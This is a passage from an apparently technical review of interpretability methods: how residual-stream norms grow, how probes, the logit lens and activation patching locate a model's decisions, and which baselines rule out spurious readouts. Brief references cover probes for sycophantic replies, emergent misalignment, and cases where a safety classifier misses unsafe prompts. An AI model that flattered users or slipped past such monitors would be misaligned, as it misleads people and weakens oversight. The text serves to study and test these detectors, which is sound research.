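Growth of this size is common. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, measured the norm, or length, of hidden states in several models. In GPT2-XL, the norm grew by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to nearly fivefold. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports growth by factors of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in a Llama model across the five layers it covers.

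Addition alone explains part of this growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers L independent updates of length 1. Their squared lengths add up, so the sum has a typical length of √L, which doubles between layer 8 and layer 32. Later layers also have to write larger updates to change a state that has already grown. The Alignment Forum post suggests that a model can't easily delete old information from the stream, so it adds larger new vectors that outweigh it.

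The extra length has little effect on the next layer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each layer normalises its input first, so its computation depends far more on a state's direction than on its length. Linear probes aren't much affected either. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes for grammatical structure on raw and on normalised states, and their best scores were 0.7755 and 0.7741 respectively. Scores for the two kinds of state differed by more than 0.015 only in the deepest layers, where the norm grew sharply. Centroid distance, by contrast, grows by the same factor as the states when they are all scaled up together.

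If the 188 questions at each Bloom level were drawn at random, the distance between two centroids would still be about 10 percent of a typical state's distance from the average (√(2/188)), and it would grow as the states spread out across layers. Shuffling the labels and replotting the curve would show how much of the rise in distance is unrelated to Bloom levels.

The norm itself isn't an ideal yardstick, because much of it may come from a large component that all states share. A better one is the scatter of states around their own centroid. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) defines the ratio

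ρ = ‖c_A − c_B‖² / (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B)

where tr Σ_A is the total variance of the states with outcome A, summed over all components. If every state becomes five times as long, the top and bottom both grow 25-fold and ρ stays the same. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) uses a similar ratio and warns that raw centroid distance misleads when the scatter changes between layers.

Dividing by scatter can change the shape of the curve. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) used such a ratio for emotions in two Qwen3 models and found that it didn't rise steadily with depth. It attributes this to very late layers increasing the scatter within each emotion. But Rana's tightness ratio rose strongly for factual answers, so norm growth can't explain that result.

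The ratio addresses the objection about scale but doesn't measure how well a classifier could separate the outcomes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the centroids were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each component had variance 1. This gives ρ = 4/(2 + 2) = 1 whatever the correlation between the components, but the best linear rule is right 84 percent of the time when the correlation is 0 and 99 percent when it is 0.9. Adding an unrelated third component with variance 100 also lowers ρ to 0.02 without making the outcomes any harder to separate. A distance that takes the full covariance into account avoids both problems, as does a held-out AUROC.

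Another option is to scale every state to length 1 before measuring. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) did this when tracking harmful intent across layers, and its detector's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, improved by 1.3 to 1.8 points. But if one huge component makes up most of a state's length, that component will mostly determine the scaling.

The raw distances in both studies are therefore compatible with separation that stops improving after the early layers. Liang and colleagues have some other evidence that it keeps improving, since their two-dimensional plots show correct and incorrect solutions overlapping in shallow layers and forming distinct clusters in the last ones. For the Bloom levels, the probe scores suggest that separation stops improving, because they level off early while the distances keep growing. Scaling alone would produce this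 pattern, although a real improvement might not show up in scores already near their ceiling.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli also steered one model along the difference between centroids. Their probe's predicted level rose by 1 to 1.5, but adding that vector would move the probe's prediction even if it didn't affect the model's output. The behavioural evidence consists of sample outputs, some of which read as more analytical after steering in early layers. Steering in deep layers often produced garbled repetition.

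### A winner first, its letter later

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to pick an option and find the letter that goes with it, two decisions that usually look like one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) looks for each decision in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. It uses 2,365 four-option school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset and 100 trivial questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?"

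The first probe was trained at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. It was weak in early layers, improved through the middle of the network, and stayed strong to the end. A probe trained on the science questions also worked on the colour questions without retraining, picking the right colour every time at layers 12 to 27 in Llama and layers 20 to 35 in Qwen.

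Wong and colleagues then trained a probe with four outcomes, one for each option, at several positions after the last option. At the line break that ends the list, the probe could read the winner in the middle layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer", but accuracy fell again in later layers. In the text "Answer: (", which comes just before the model's reply, the winner was hard to read until late layers, where accuracy rose sharply and often reached its ceiling. They suggest that attention had by then copied the winner to where the model would use it.

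In the training questions, the options were always lettered in order from A, so a probe could succeed by reading either the correct option's position in the list or its letter. To separate these, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the options in place. For example, if white is correct in the list "(C) white, (A) grey, (D) black, (B) brown", the correct position is first but the correct letter is C. They applied the probes trained on the original questions to these prompts and scored them against both the position and the letter.

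| Position | Scored by place in the list | Scored by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Strong in middle layers | Collapses at every layer |
| "Answer: (" | Collapses close to the reply | Rises late, nearly to the ceiling |

A probe that read only an option's place in the list would still match the shuffled letter a quarter of the time, so we should expect its accuracy to fall to around 25 percent. The crossover is strong evidence that the two positions hold different information. Wong and colleagues describe the early signal as a choice "in content space", but the probe was reading the option's place in the list ("first option") rather than its content ("white").

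Each onset is correct for its own position and label, but a researcher who recorded only the last prompt token would miss the earlier one.

The weak point of the study is the label used to train the winner probe. Wong and colleagues trained the probe on the correct option but also describe it as predicting the model's output. The model usually picks the correct option on easy questions, so only the questions it gets wrong could show whether the probe predicts the model's choice or the correct option. Wong and colleagues don't analyse those questions separately.

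They also tested whether the models use these signals, with activation patching. They ran the model on an original prompt and on an altered one, in which either the letters or the contents of two options had changed places. They then copied part of the hidden state from the original run into the altered run. The result is a score for how far this restores the original answer:

faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_altered) / (ℓ_original − ℓ_altered)

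Here ℓ is the model's score for the original answer's letter in each run. A restoration value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means full restoration. At the line breaks after the options, the researchers copied either the whole state or only its component along the probe's direction. They matched options between the two prompts by text or by letter.

| Copied part and matching | Llama, letters moved | Llama, contents moved | Qwen, letters moved | Qwen, contents moved |
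|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction, same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state, same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state, same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The probe's direction may simply mark an option as right, and the model may use that mark when it picks a letter. This would explain the first two rows more simply than Wong and colleagues' inference that the direction is tied to the letter. Suppose white is the right answer, and its letter changes from A to B while grey becomes A. Matching options by text copies white's high score onto white, whose score is already high, so nothing should change. Matching by letter copies that score onto grey, which moves the model towards answering A.

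Patching the four-way winner signal, by contrast, had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer". The effect began to grow at the colon and was large at the opening bracket just before the reply. So the winner was readable at the end of the list, but changing it there hardly affected the answer. Perhaps the model attends back to the marks on the individual options when it produces a letter, and the early winner signal is a by-product. Wong and colleagues accept that the early signal doesn't control the answer by itself. Their two stages are well supported as a description of what is readable where, but there is less evidence that the model relies on those steps to answer.

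### Reading layers through the output vocabulary

The logit lens reads a layer without training anything. It takes the hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final steps to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

scores = Norm(h) · W_out

The model uses the matrix W_out to compute its token scores. The difference between the scores for two tokens, such as A and B, is a weighted sum of the normalised state's components. For a choice between two tokens, the logit lens is therefore a linear probe whose weights come from the model. Its main advantage over a trained probe is that it can't overfit to the researcher's labels.

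Csordás and colleagues applied it to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B and compared the result with the model's actual output. The match began to improve around the middle of the network, and from there the five most probable tokens at each layer increasingly overlapped with the final five. From this and the small updates in late layers, they concluded that the second half of the network mainly refines the next-token prediction.

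The model may already have an answer in the first half of its layers even if the logit lens gives a poor match there, because the logit lens requires the answer to be in the last layer's format. Trained probes and centroids don't. Rana's centroids, for instance, still identified the answer after he had removed the output vectors of all the answer words. The tuned lens, which Liang and colleagues credit to Belrose and colleagues (2023), reduces this problem by training a linear map for each layer that translates its states into the last layer's format. The maps are trained to match the model's own predictions on ordinary text, so they need no labels, but each map has about 17 million weights to fit if the states have 4,096 components.

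Both lenses predict the next token, so they suit decisions that show up there, such as whether a reply opens with the tool-call marker. They are less useful for decisions the model expresses later. For example, Wong and colleagues could read the winning option at the line break, but the next token there is the start of "Answer", so a lens working as intended would show that token instead of the winner.

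If a probe detects the decision at layer 15 but the logit lens doesn't until layer 25, the model may have computed the answer by layer 15 and converted it into output format by layer 25. Or the probe may be detecting something that correlates with the answer, such as the prompt's topic or wording.

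## Ruling out other explanations for a successful readout

A good held-out score shows that something in the hidden states predicts the outcome. It may be the decision, but it may also be a verb correlated with the outcome, the layout of the task or the model's general uncertainty. Each check rules out only some of these explanations, so one baseline is rarely enough.

### Has the probe memorised the labels?

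If the same few verbs appear in the training and test requests, and each verb usually leads to the same outcome, a probe can score well by memorising which outcome goes with each verb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise in this way.

Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "the" might always count as a plural noun. Grammar is useless here, and a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

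selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Making the MLP much smaller raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

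Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for linear probes.

| Hidden states | Accuracy on real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but clearly less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on word identity. A probe for a decision could score well in early layers for the same reason.

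To build a control task for tool calls, a researcher can assign a random outcome to each verb, or to each person asked about, and fit the same kind of probe to predict it. In the earlier example with four questions about each of 50 people, a probe would do almost perfectly on this task under a random split, which would show that the split lets it rely on recognizing people. If the split keeps each person's questions together, the control score has to be near chance, so selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus about 50 percent.

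Researchers often use a simpler control, shuffling the labels of individual examples. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of how models represent emotions, reports 63.6 percent accuracy with the real labels and 10.6 percent with shuffled training labels. Chance is 10.0 percent, so luck doesn't explain the real score. But shuffling individual labels also gives near-duplicates different labels, so unlike a control task, it can't reveal leakage between them.

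Shuffling is most useful when a researcher repeats it many times, refitting the probe and choosing the layer again each time. If none of 99 shuffles reaches the real score, the p-value is 1/100. Refitting matters because the fitted weights vary too. In simulations in *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a test that resampled the examples but kept the fitted probe fixed raised false alarms up to 9 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for shuffling with refitting.

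### Is it the probe or the hidden states?

Control tasks rely on the assumption that random labels can't be in the hidden states, so any success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Logistic regression scored 48.75 percent on the trained model's hidden states and 35.76 percent on the random model's. An MLP scored 69.58 and 45.71 percent. If success depended only on the probe, each probe would have scored the same on both models.

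They also tried a method without a separate classifier, which trains extra input vectors that prompt GPT-2 itself to produce the tag. This method had the worst selectivity, at 19.80 points, against 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for logistic regression. But with random weights it got only 13.14 percent of the real tags right, hardly better than always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP got 47.89 percent. A probe that reads only what the model has learned should do badly with random weights, so by this check the prompting method was the best of the three.

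When the goal is to find decisions, this objection changes how we interpret control tasks more than how we use them. High accuracy on a control task still means that the probe could be looking up verbs, whether the probe's size or the hidden states make that easy.

### Counting the bits

Accuracy also doesn't show how much data a probe needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. They imagine a sender who knows the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the hidden states. If both have the same probe, and it gives the true label a probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits to send. A label takes 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.

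The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, and online coding gets around this by sending the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the second block, retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. With S blocks, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1), for i from 1 to S − 1

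where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, suppose we send 1,000 tool-use decisions in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. At layer 20, a probe trained on the first 100 gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 every time. The first 100 decisions take 1 bit each and the other 900 take about 0.152 bits each, so the total is about 237 bits. At layer 10, the probe gives the true outcome a probability of 0.5 after 100 examples, 0.6 after 200 and 0.9 only after 400, so the total is about 439 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the outcome is much easier to learn at layer 20.

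Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large nonlinear probe. At ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5 percent on the real tags and 91.9 percent on the random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 515. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet include context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), but the real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

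A short description length shows that the labels follow a pattern that is easy to learn from the hidden states. A verb that always leads to a tool call creates such a pattern, so neither description length nor selectivity on shuffled requests can rule out the verb as the explanation.

### Does the text give the outcome away?

The direct check is to train another classifier on the prompt's text alone. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count each word in the prompt and give rare words more weight. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) predicted whether a prompt was unsafe using single words, words and adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or the prompt's length alone. Character sequences worked best, so it is worth trying more than one kind of text classifier before attributing a probe's success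 to the hidden states.

A probe's accuracy can look much less impressive when compared with a text baseline instead of chance. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the layer-11 probe scored 63.6 percent, which is 54 points above chance but only 9 points above the 54.6 percent scored by a TF-IDF classifier.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied this check to an actual decision, whether a small model that doesn't know an answer refuses or makes one up. Kazei gave three models 784 questions, recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token, and trained probes to tell upcoming refusals from wrong answers. Kazei compared these probes with text classifiers that used either word counts or numeric features of the text, the latter with and without the question's subject area and expected difficulty. The table shows how far the probe at the best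 layer beat the strongest text classifier.

| Model | Margin over the best text classifier |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 points |

The Llama margin is within the variation between test splits. Kazei also points out that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, while the text's score is the best of only four classifiers, so we should expect a small positive margin even if the hidden states add nothing. When Kazei tried to predict whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the margin was 2.4 points, again within the noise.

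A text baseline was essential here because a probe could do well by detecting recent dates. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Kazei also added obscure questions about older events, to make a question's date a less reliable sign of whether the model could answer it.

How much of a probe's success the text alone can explain depends heavily on the label. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a TF-IDF classifier for flattering or overly agreeable replies came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe for Gemma. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports scores of 0.83 from the text and 0.97 from hidden states, and attributes the gap to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning word counts don't capture. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*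 (2026) found that probes were better than text-based classifiers at recognising most kinds of reasoning step, but slightly worse at recognising when a model was breaking a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases for this.

Probes for malicious prompts have drawn particular criticism. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple word sequences detected such prompts about as well as probes did. The paper instead predicted when a safety classifier would disagree with the policy it was meant to enforce. Text features caught 7 to 56 percent of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, while the classifier's internal states caught 29 to 81 percent.

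### What a tie with the text means

The model may have decided by the probed layer even when a classifier trained on the text predicts the outcome as well as a probe trained on the hidden states. Suppose the model calls a tool whenever the request contains "write". Both classifiers would then be perfect whether the model decided at layer 3 or at layer 30, so the probe's score isn't evidence about which layer it was.

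*Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose whether to intervene or abstain. Before the model began reasoning, probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly, and the paper warns against treating such scores as evidence that the model had already committed to a choice. After the reasoning, the probes beat the classifier by a wide margin. But the classifier saw only the prompt, so a fair test of the later states would also need to give it the reasoning text, which may already mention the action.

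The text classifier also has to be simpler than the model. A second copy of the model could predict every reply from the prompt, at least without random sampling, and no probe could beat it. Sentence embeddings from a smaller model are a reasonable upper limit on the classifier's complexity, because they capture some meaning but not the larger model's choices.

Another baseline is a probe on the starting vectors, before the first layer. At a chat model's last prompt token, this probe will score at chance even if the prompt's wording is enough to predict the decision, because that token rarely differs between requests. Averaging the starting vectors over the whole prompt makes the comparison fairer.

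### New wordings, topics and formats

A text classifier can miss cues that a probe uses, so a researcher should also test the probe on requests where familiar cues are absent or misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong kind of capability. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the capability correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for classifiers using word sequences or sentence embeddings.

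For tool calls, a researcher can leave whole groups out of the probe's training data, such as every request with a given verb, all the arithmetic problems or all the prompts in one template. If the probe still predicts the model's action on the held-out group, it is unlikely to depend on that verb, topic or template. If it fails, the researcher can train a new probe on part of that group. If the new probe predicts the action on the rest of the group, that would suggest the outcome is readable in both groups but along different directions.

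Kazei moved probes for correct answers between three question sets without retraining them. Llama's probes kept about 81 percent of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, but Qwen's and Gemma's lost most of theirs.

Braun studies how to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training. Many test sets for this task compare older texts that the model could have seen with newer ones that it couldn't. On several of them, a classifier without access to the model can tell the two groups apart by topic and style, so a probe could be doing the same. Braun cites a probe that scored an AUROC of 0.698 on such a set, but only 0.540 and 0.519 when both groups came from the same dataset, although the models also differed.

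Braun also found that surface differences aren't equally readable at every layer. In one comparison of older and newer texts, the score from surface differences varied by 29.1 accuracy points across a model's layers. A rise in probe accuracy with depth can therefore come from the wording. Subtracting the curve of a placebo, a comparison in which only surface differences can help the probe, can correct for this, but estimating that curve adds noise. Braun's one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075 before accounting for this noise and 0.0745 after.

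### Is the probe reading the task's format?

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy at layer 32. A probe for the benchmark necessarily scored 100 percent too, because all the problems of each type came from a single benchmark.

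To test whether format explained the probe's accuracy, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the reply, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, which is chance level. They conclude that the original result came entirely from format.

That conclusion is too strong. Subtracting each benchmark's average also subtracts each reasoning type's average, because the benchmarks and reasoning types divide the problems into the same groups. A linear probe would have almost nothing left to use even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues accept that this step may remove real signal and suggest repeating it without the benchmark label. They also report that the number of options alone predicts the reasoning type 33.3 percent of the time, which seems too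 low. Only the abductive problems had two options, so answering "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four would be right two thirds of the time.

The study does establish that this design can't distinguish reasoning type from format. No later correction can fix that, so the data must contain different outcomes in the same format. Such data are easier to get for decisions than for reasoning types, since a model will often call a calculator for one arithmetic problem and not for the next. Shuffling the answer letters serves the same purpose in multiple-choice questions.

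When format and outcome overlap only partly, regression can help separate their effects. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of a probe and predicts the hidden state from a list of features. It then drops one group of features, refits, and measures how much more of the variance goes unexplained. Grammar and vocabulary each explained variance that the other could not. For tool calls, the list might contain the request's topic, verb, length and format as well as the outcome. If dropping the outcome makes no difference on held-out requests, the other features may account for the probe's success.

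### Is it reading confidence?

Suppose a model searches the web whenever it is unsure of an answer. A probe that detects uncertainty will then predict searches, and a researcher could mistake it for a probe that detects the decision to search.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much a model's confidence can contribute to a probe's score. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any token.

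To control for confidence and the length of the hidden state, Carmichael ranked the tokens by these two measures and by probe score and loss. Carmichael then used a linear regression on the confidence and length rankings to predict the other two, subtracted the predictions, and correlated the remainders. In GPT-2, the correlation between probe score and loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, this control reduced the correlation by 60.3 percent on average, with the smallest reduction, 43.8 percent, in GPT-2.

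Some correlation usually remained after controlling for other explanations. In GPT-2, it was 0.319 after a nonlinear control for confidence, and 0.211 after also controlling for the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. Probes with random weights or shuffled labels scored near zero.

To check whether uncertainty explains a probe's success at reading tool-call decisions, a researcher can control for the model's confidence in its answer when no tool is available. This is a better control than the probability of the tool-call marker at the start of the reply, which measures the decision itself. Controlling for that probability would remove what the probe is supposed to find. The researcher can then compare requests with similar confidence but different decisions. If the probe still distinguishes them, uncertainty alone can't explain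 its score. If it doesn't, the model may base its decision on confidence, and the probe can't separate the two.

Testing whether accuracy improves when the hidden state is added to a classifier that already uses confidence can give a false positive. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tried a similar comparison in image models, choosing classifiers by accuracy, and reported an improvement in 11 of 20 runs when the added numbers were pure noise.

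### Would any large network do?

A probe can read some outcomes from a network that has not been trained. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed Pythia-6.9B for the indirect object of a sentence, such as who received a gift, and the probe was 92.8 percent accurate before the model's training began. Fitting the same probe to a copy of the model with random weights is therefore a useful baseline. For a decision, this baseline largely repeats the text check, because a random network can't contain the trained model's choice but transforms the prompt in many ways that a probe can exploit.

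Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why this works so well. Each unit in a wide random network computes a different curved function of the input. With enough of them, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth quantity. They distinguish two measures of how well a hidden state h matches a set of known quantities z, such as an object's coordinates:

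- Forward R² is the share of the variance in z that a linear function of h predicts. This is the ordinary probe score for a numerical label.
- Reverse R² is the share of the variance in h that a linear function of z predicts, or 1 − E‖h − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖², with W and μ fitted by least squares.

A random network can have a high forward R² because z only has to be somewhere in h. For a high reverse R², z has to account for most of the variation in h.

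One test used pairs of random numbers, converted into 256 waves and passed through a small network. At a width of about 100, a network with random weights already reached a forward R² near 1. The reverse measure clearly distinguished the random network from networks trained to report the two numbers.

| Network, width 1,024 | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
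| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights. If the two numbers vary only slightly inside the network, its final step needs large weights to read them, so the penalty pushes the network to make them vary more.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested real models, but only vision models. They probed DINOv3, an image network, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. Forward R² was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for random weights when they tuned the probe's penalty. Reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for random weights. Training had clearly added structure related to the positions, though most of the variation in the hidden states was unrelated to them.

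The reverse R² usually can't reach 1, because a linear function of r independent quantities can vary in at most r dimensions. It therefore can't explain more variance than the r directions with the most variance contain. On one of the two sets of drawings, DINOv3 reached 35 percent of this limit, and the random version reached 5 percent.

For a decision with two outcomes, reverse R² adds little. If the outcomes are equally common, it equals ρ/(ρ + 2), where ρ is the previous section's ratio of centroid distance to scatter, so unrelated variation lowers it too. Nearly any single decision in a language model should have a low reverse R², because the hidden state also has to hold everything else the model needs, so a low value doesn't show that the decision is unreadable or that the model ignores it.

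### When the probe finds nothing

A probe that scores at chance is weak evidence that the information is absent. The label may be in the wrong form, as black and white were for Othello, or the information may be at another position. The experiment may also be too small. With 100 balanced test requests, a probe has to score above about 58 percent to beat chance convincingly, and it will do so four times out of five only if its true accuracy is around 62 percent or higher. A probe that fails this test could therefore still have a true accuracy of 55 or 60 percent.

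A probe trained on too little data can fail consistently, so agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that it had enough data. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Carmichael's probes detected almost no signal with fewer than about 400,000 training tokens, and their results barely changed between runs. The signal appeared only above about 540,000 tokens.

A researcher can measure sensitivity more directly by planting a signal and checking whether the probe detects it. After shuffling the labels and choosing a direction u, the researcher adds αu to the hidden state of every example with one label and subtracts αu from the others. Repeating the whole procedure with several values of α shows how strong the signal must be for the probe to detect it reliably.

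*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) similarly tested detection with a planted signal after getting a negative result for descriptions of a network's state during training. Detection became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real data. The negative result therefore rules out a strong signal of the planted kind, but not a weak one. Planting a linear signal also does not test whether the probe can find a nonlinear one.

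Planting a known direction can also test a measurement that returns a number. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that an exponent was 2 throughout a model, and interprets this as the absence of something unusual. The researchers had first planted a direction with an exponent of 4, and their method returned 4.00, so it probably doesn't return 2 for every input.

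The planted signal needs checking too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) removed directions from Pythia models that should have mattered for predicting particular words, to see whether its test would detect them. The detection rate was 100 percent at one layer of one model and 7 percent at a layer of another. But in the latter case, removing the direction had the opposite of the intended effect 93 percent of the time, so the low detection rate is weak evidence about how well the test works.

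Planting the signal in real hidden states is better than planting it in simulated data, which can understate the noise. In simulations, Braun's method could detect a difference of one or two accuracy points four times out of five. On real models, the correction for surface differences was much noisier, and the method found nothing even in models that researchers had deliberately trained on the benchmark. Braun leaves open whether such a signal exists.

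### Which check for which explanation?

| Rival explanation | Check | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised outcomes for particular words or people | Control task with a random outcome for each word or person; description length | The probe does nearly as well on the random outcomes, or their code is nearly as short |
| The score is luck or comes from choosing the best layer | Shuffled labels, with refitting and a new choice of layer each time | Shuffled labels often score as high as the real ones |
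| The prompt's wording gives the outcome away | Text-only classifiers; verbs and topics left out of training | The text predicts the outcome equally well, or the probe fails on new wordings |
| The probe reads the task's format or source | Different outcomes within the same format | The probe falls to chance within each format |
| The probe reads confidence | Requests with similar confidence but different outcomes | The probe can't tell these requests apart |
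| Any large network would allow the readout | The same probe on a copy with random weights | The random copy scores as high |
| The probe failed because it was too insensitive (for claims that a decision is absent) | A planted signal of known strength | The probe also misses planted signals large enough to matter |

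## Changing the hidden state to test whether the model uses the decision

The checks so far compare readouts of unmodified hidden states, so at best they show that a state contains the decision. To test whether later layers use the decision, a researcher has to change the state.

### Patching, steering and centroid moves

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Wong and colleagues used it on multiple-choice questions. To study tool use, the researcher copies a state from a prompt that leads to a tool call into the same layer and position of a similar prompt that leads to a direct answer. If the model now calls the tool, the copied state contains something the decision depends on. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where such states occur.

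Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to put their probes. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced some of its hidden states with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Replacing states in three places pushed the model towards "TRUE": at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and just before the reply. The states at the city's name probably matter only because they determine which city the statement is about. A patch can therefore change the answer even if the state holds only information the decision depends on, rather than the decision itself. Marks and Tegmark probed for truth in the states at the end of the statement.

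Patching replaces everything in a state, so it can't show which part of the state mattered. Steering is more specific, because it adds one chosen vector v:

h' = h + αv

The vector can be a probe's weights or a difference in means, and α sets the strength. A centroid move is steering with the vector from the centroid of the answer the model gave to the centroid of another answer:

h' = h + (c_target − c_given)

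This keeps the state's offset from its old centroid, so it preserves whatever distinguished this request from others with the same answer. It also has no strength parameter to tune.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Let z be the model's score for the tool-call marker before it turns scores into probabilities. The average score is z_call on prompts that lead to a call and z_text on prompts that lead to ordinary text. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of a vector v as a share of the gap between them:

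sufficiency = (z_text after adding v − z_text) / (z_call − z_text)

necessity = (z_call − z_call after subtracting v) / (z_call − z_text)

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the vector covers the whole natural gap.

Both names promise more than the formulas deliver. A vector is sufficient only together with everything else in the prompt, such as a description of the tool. The necessity score has a bigger problem. If calls sit at +1 along some direction and direct answers at −1, subtracting the difference of 2 turns a call state into a direct-answer state, while removing the information would leave it at 0. A high score shows that the model can be pushed out of a call, but not that it has no other way of reaching one. (Erasure, which deletes directions, comes closer to testing that.)

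High sufficiency can also be easy to achieve. In Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues found 18 components whose outputs, when copied from a tool-calling run, restored the entire score. But randomly chosen sets of the same size restored 98 percent of it. Without that comparison, the full restoration would have suggested that those 18 components were the mechanism.

### Controls

The most common control is a random vector of the same length, which tests whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. A very small disturbance is enough to produce some outcomes. Sadeghi and Becker pushed three models towards saying that they didn't know the answer. Among wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, a random push with the same side effects raised abstentions by 7, 9 and 1 percentage points, compared with 44, 30 and 18 points for the intended direction. They conclude that any push can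 change uncertain answers. The control therefore has to use the same examples as the main test, and more than one random vector.

A random vector is also a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, its typical cosine with any particular direction is about 1/64, so adding it barely moves the hidden state along the directions the model uses. If the chosen vector has a larger effect than a random one, that shows that its direction affects the output, but not that it carries this particular decision. Two stricter controls are moving the state towards a third outcome's centroid, which should produce the third outcome, and moving it along the direction of an unrelated decision, like the true-or-false vector that Esakkiraja and colleagues used.

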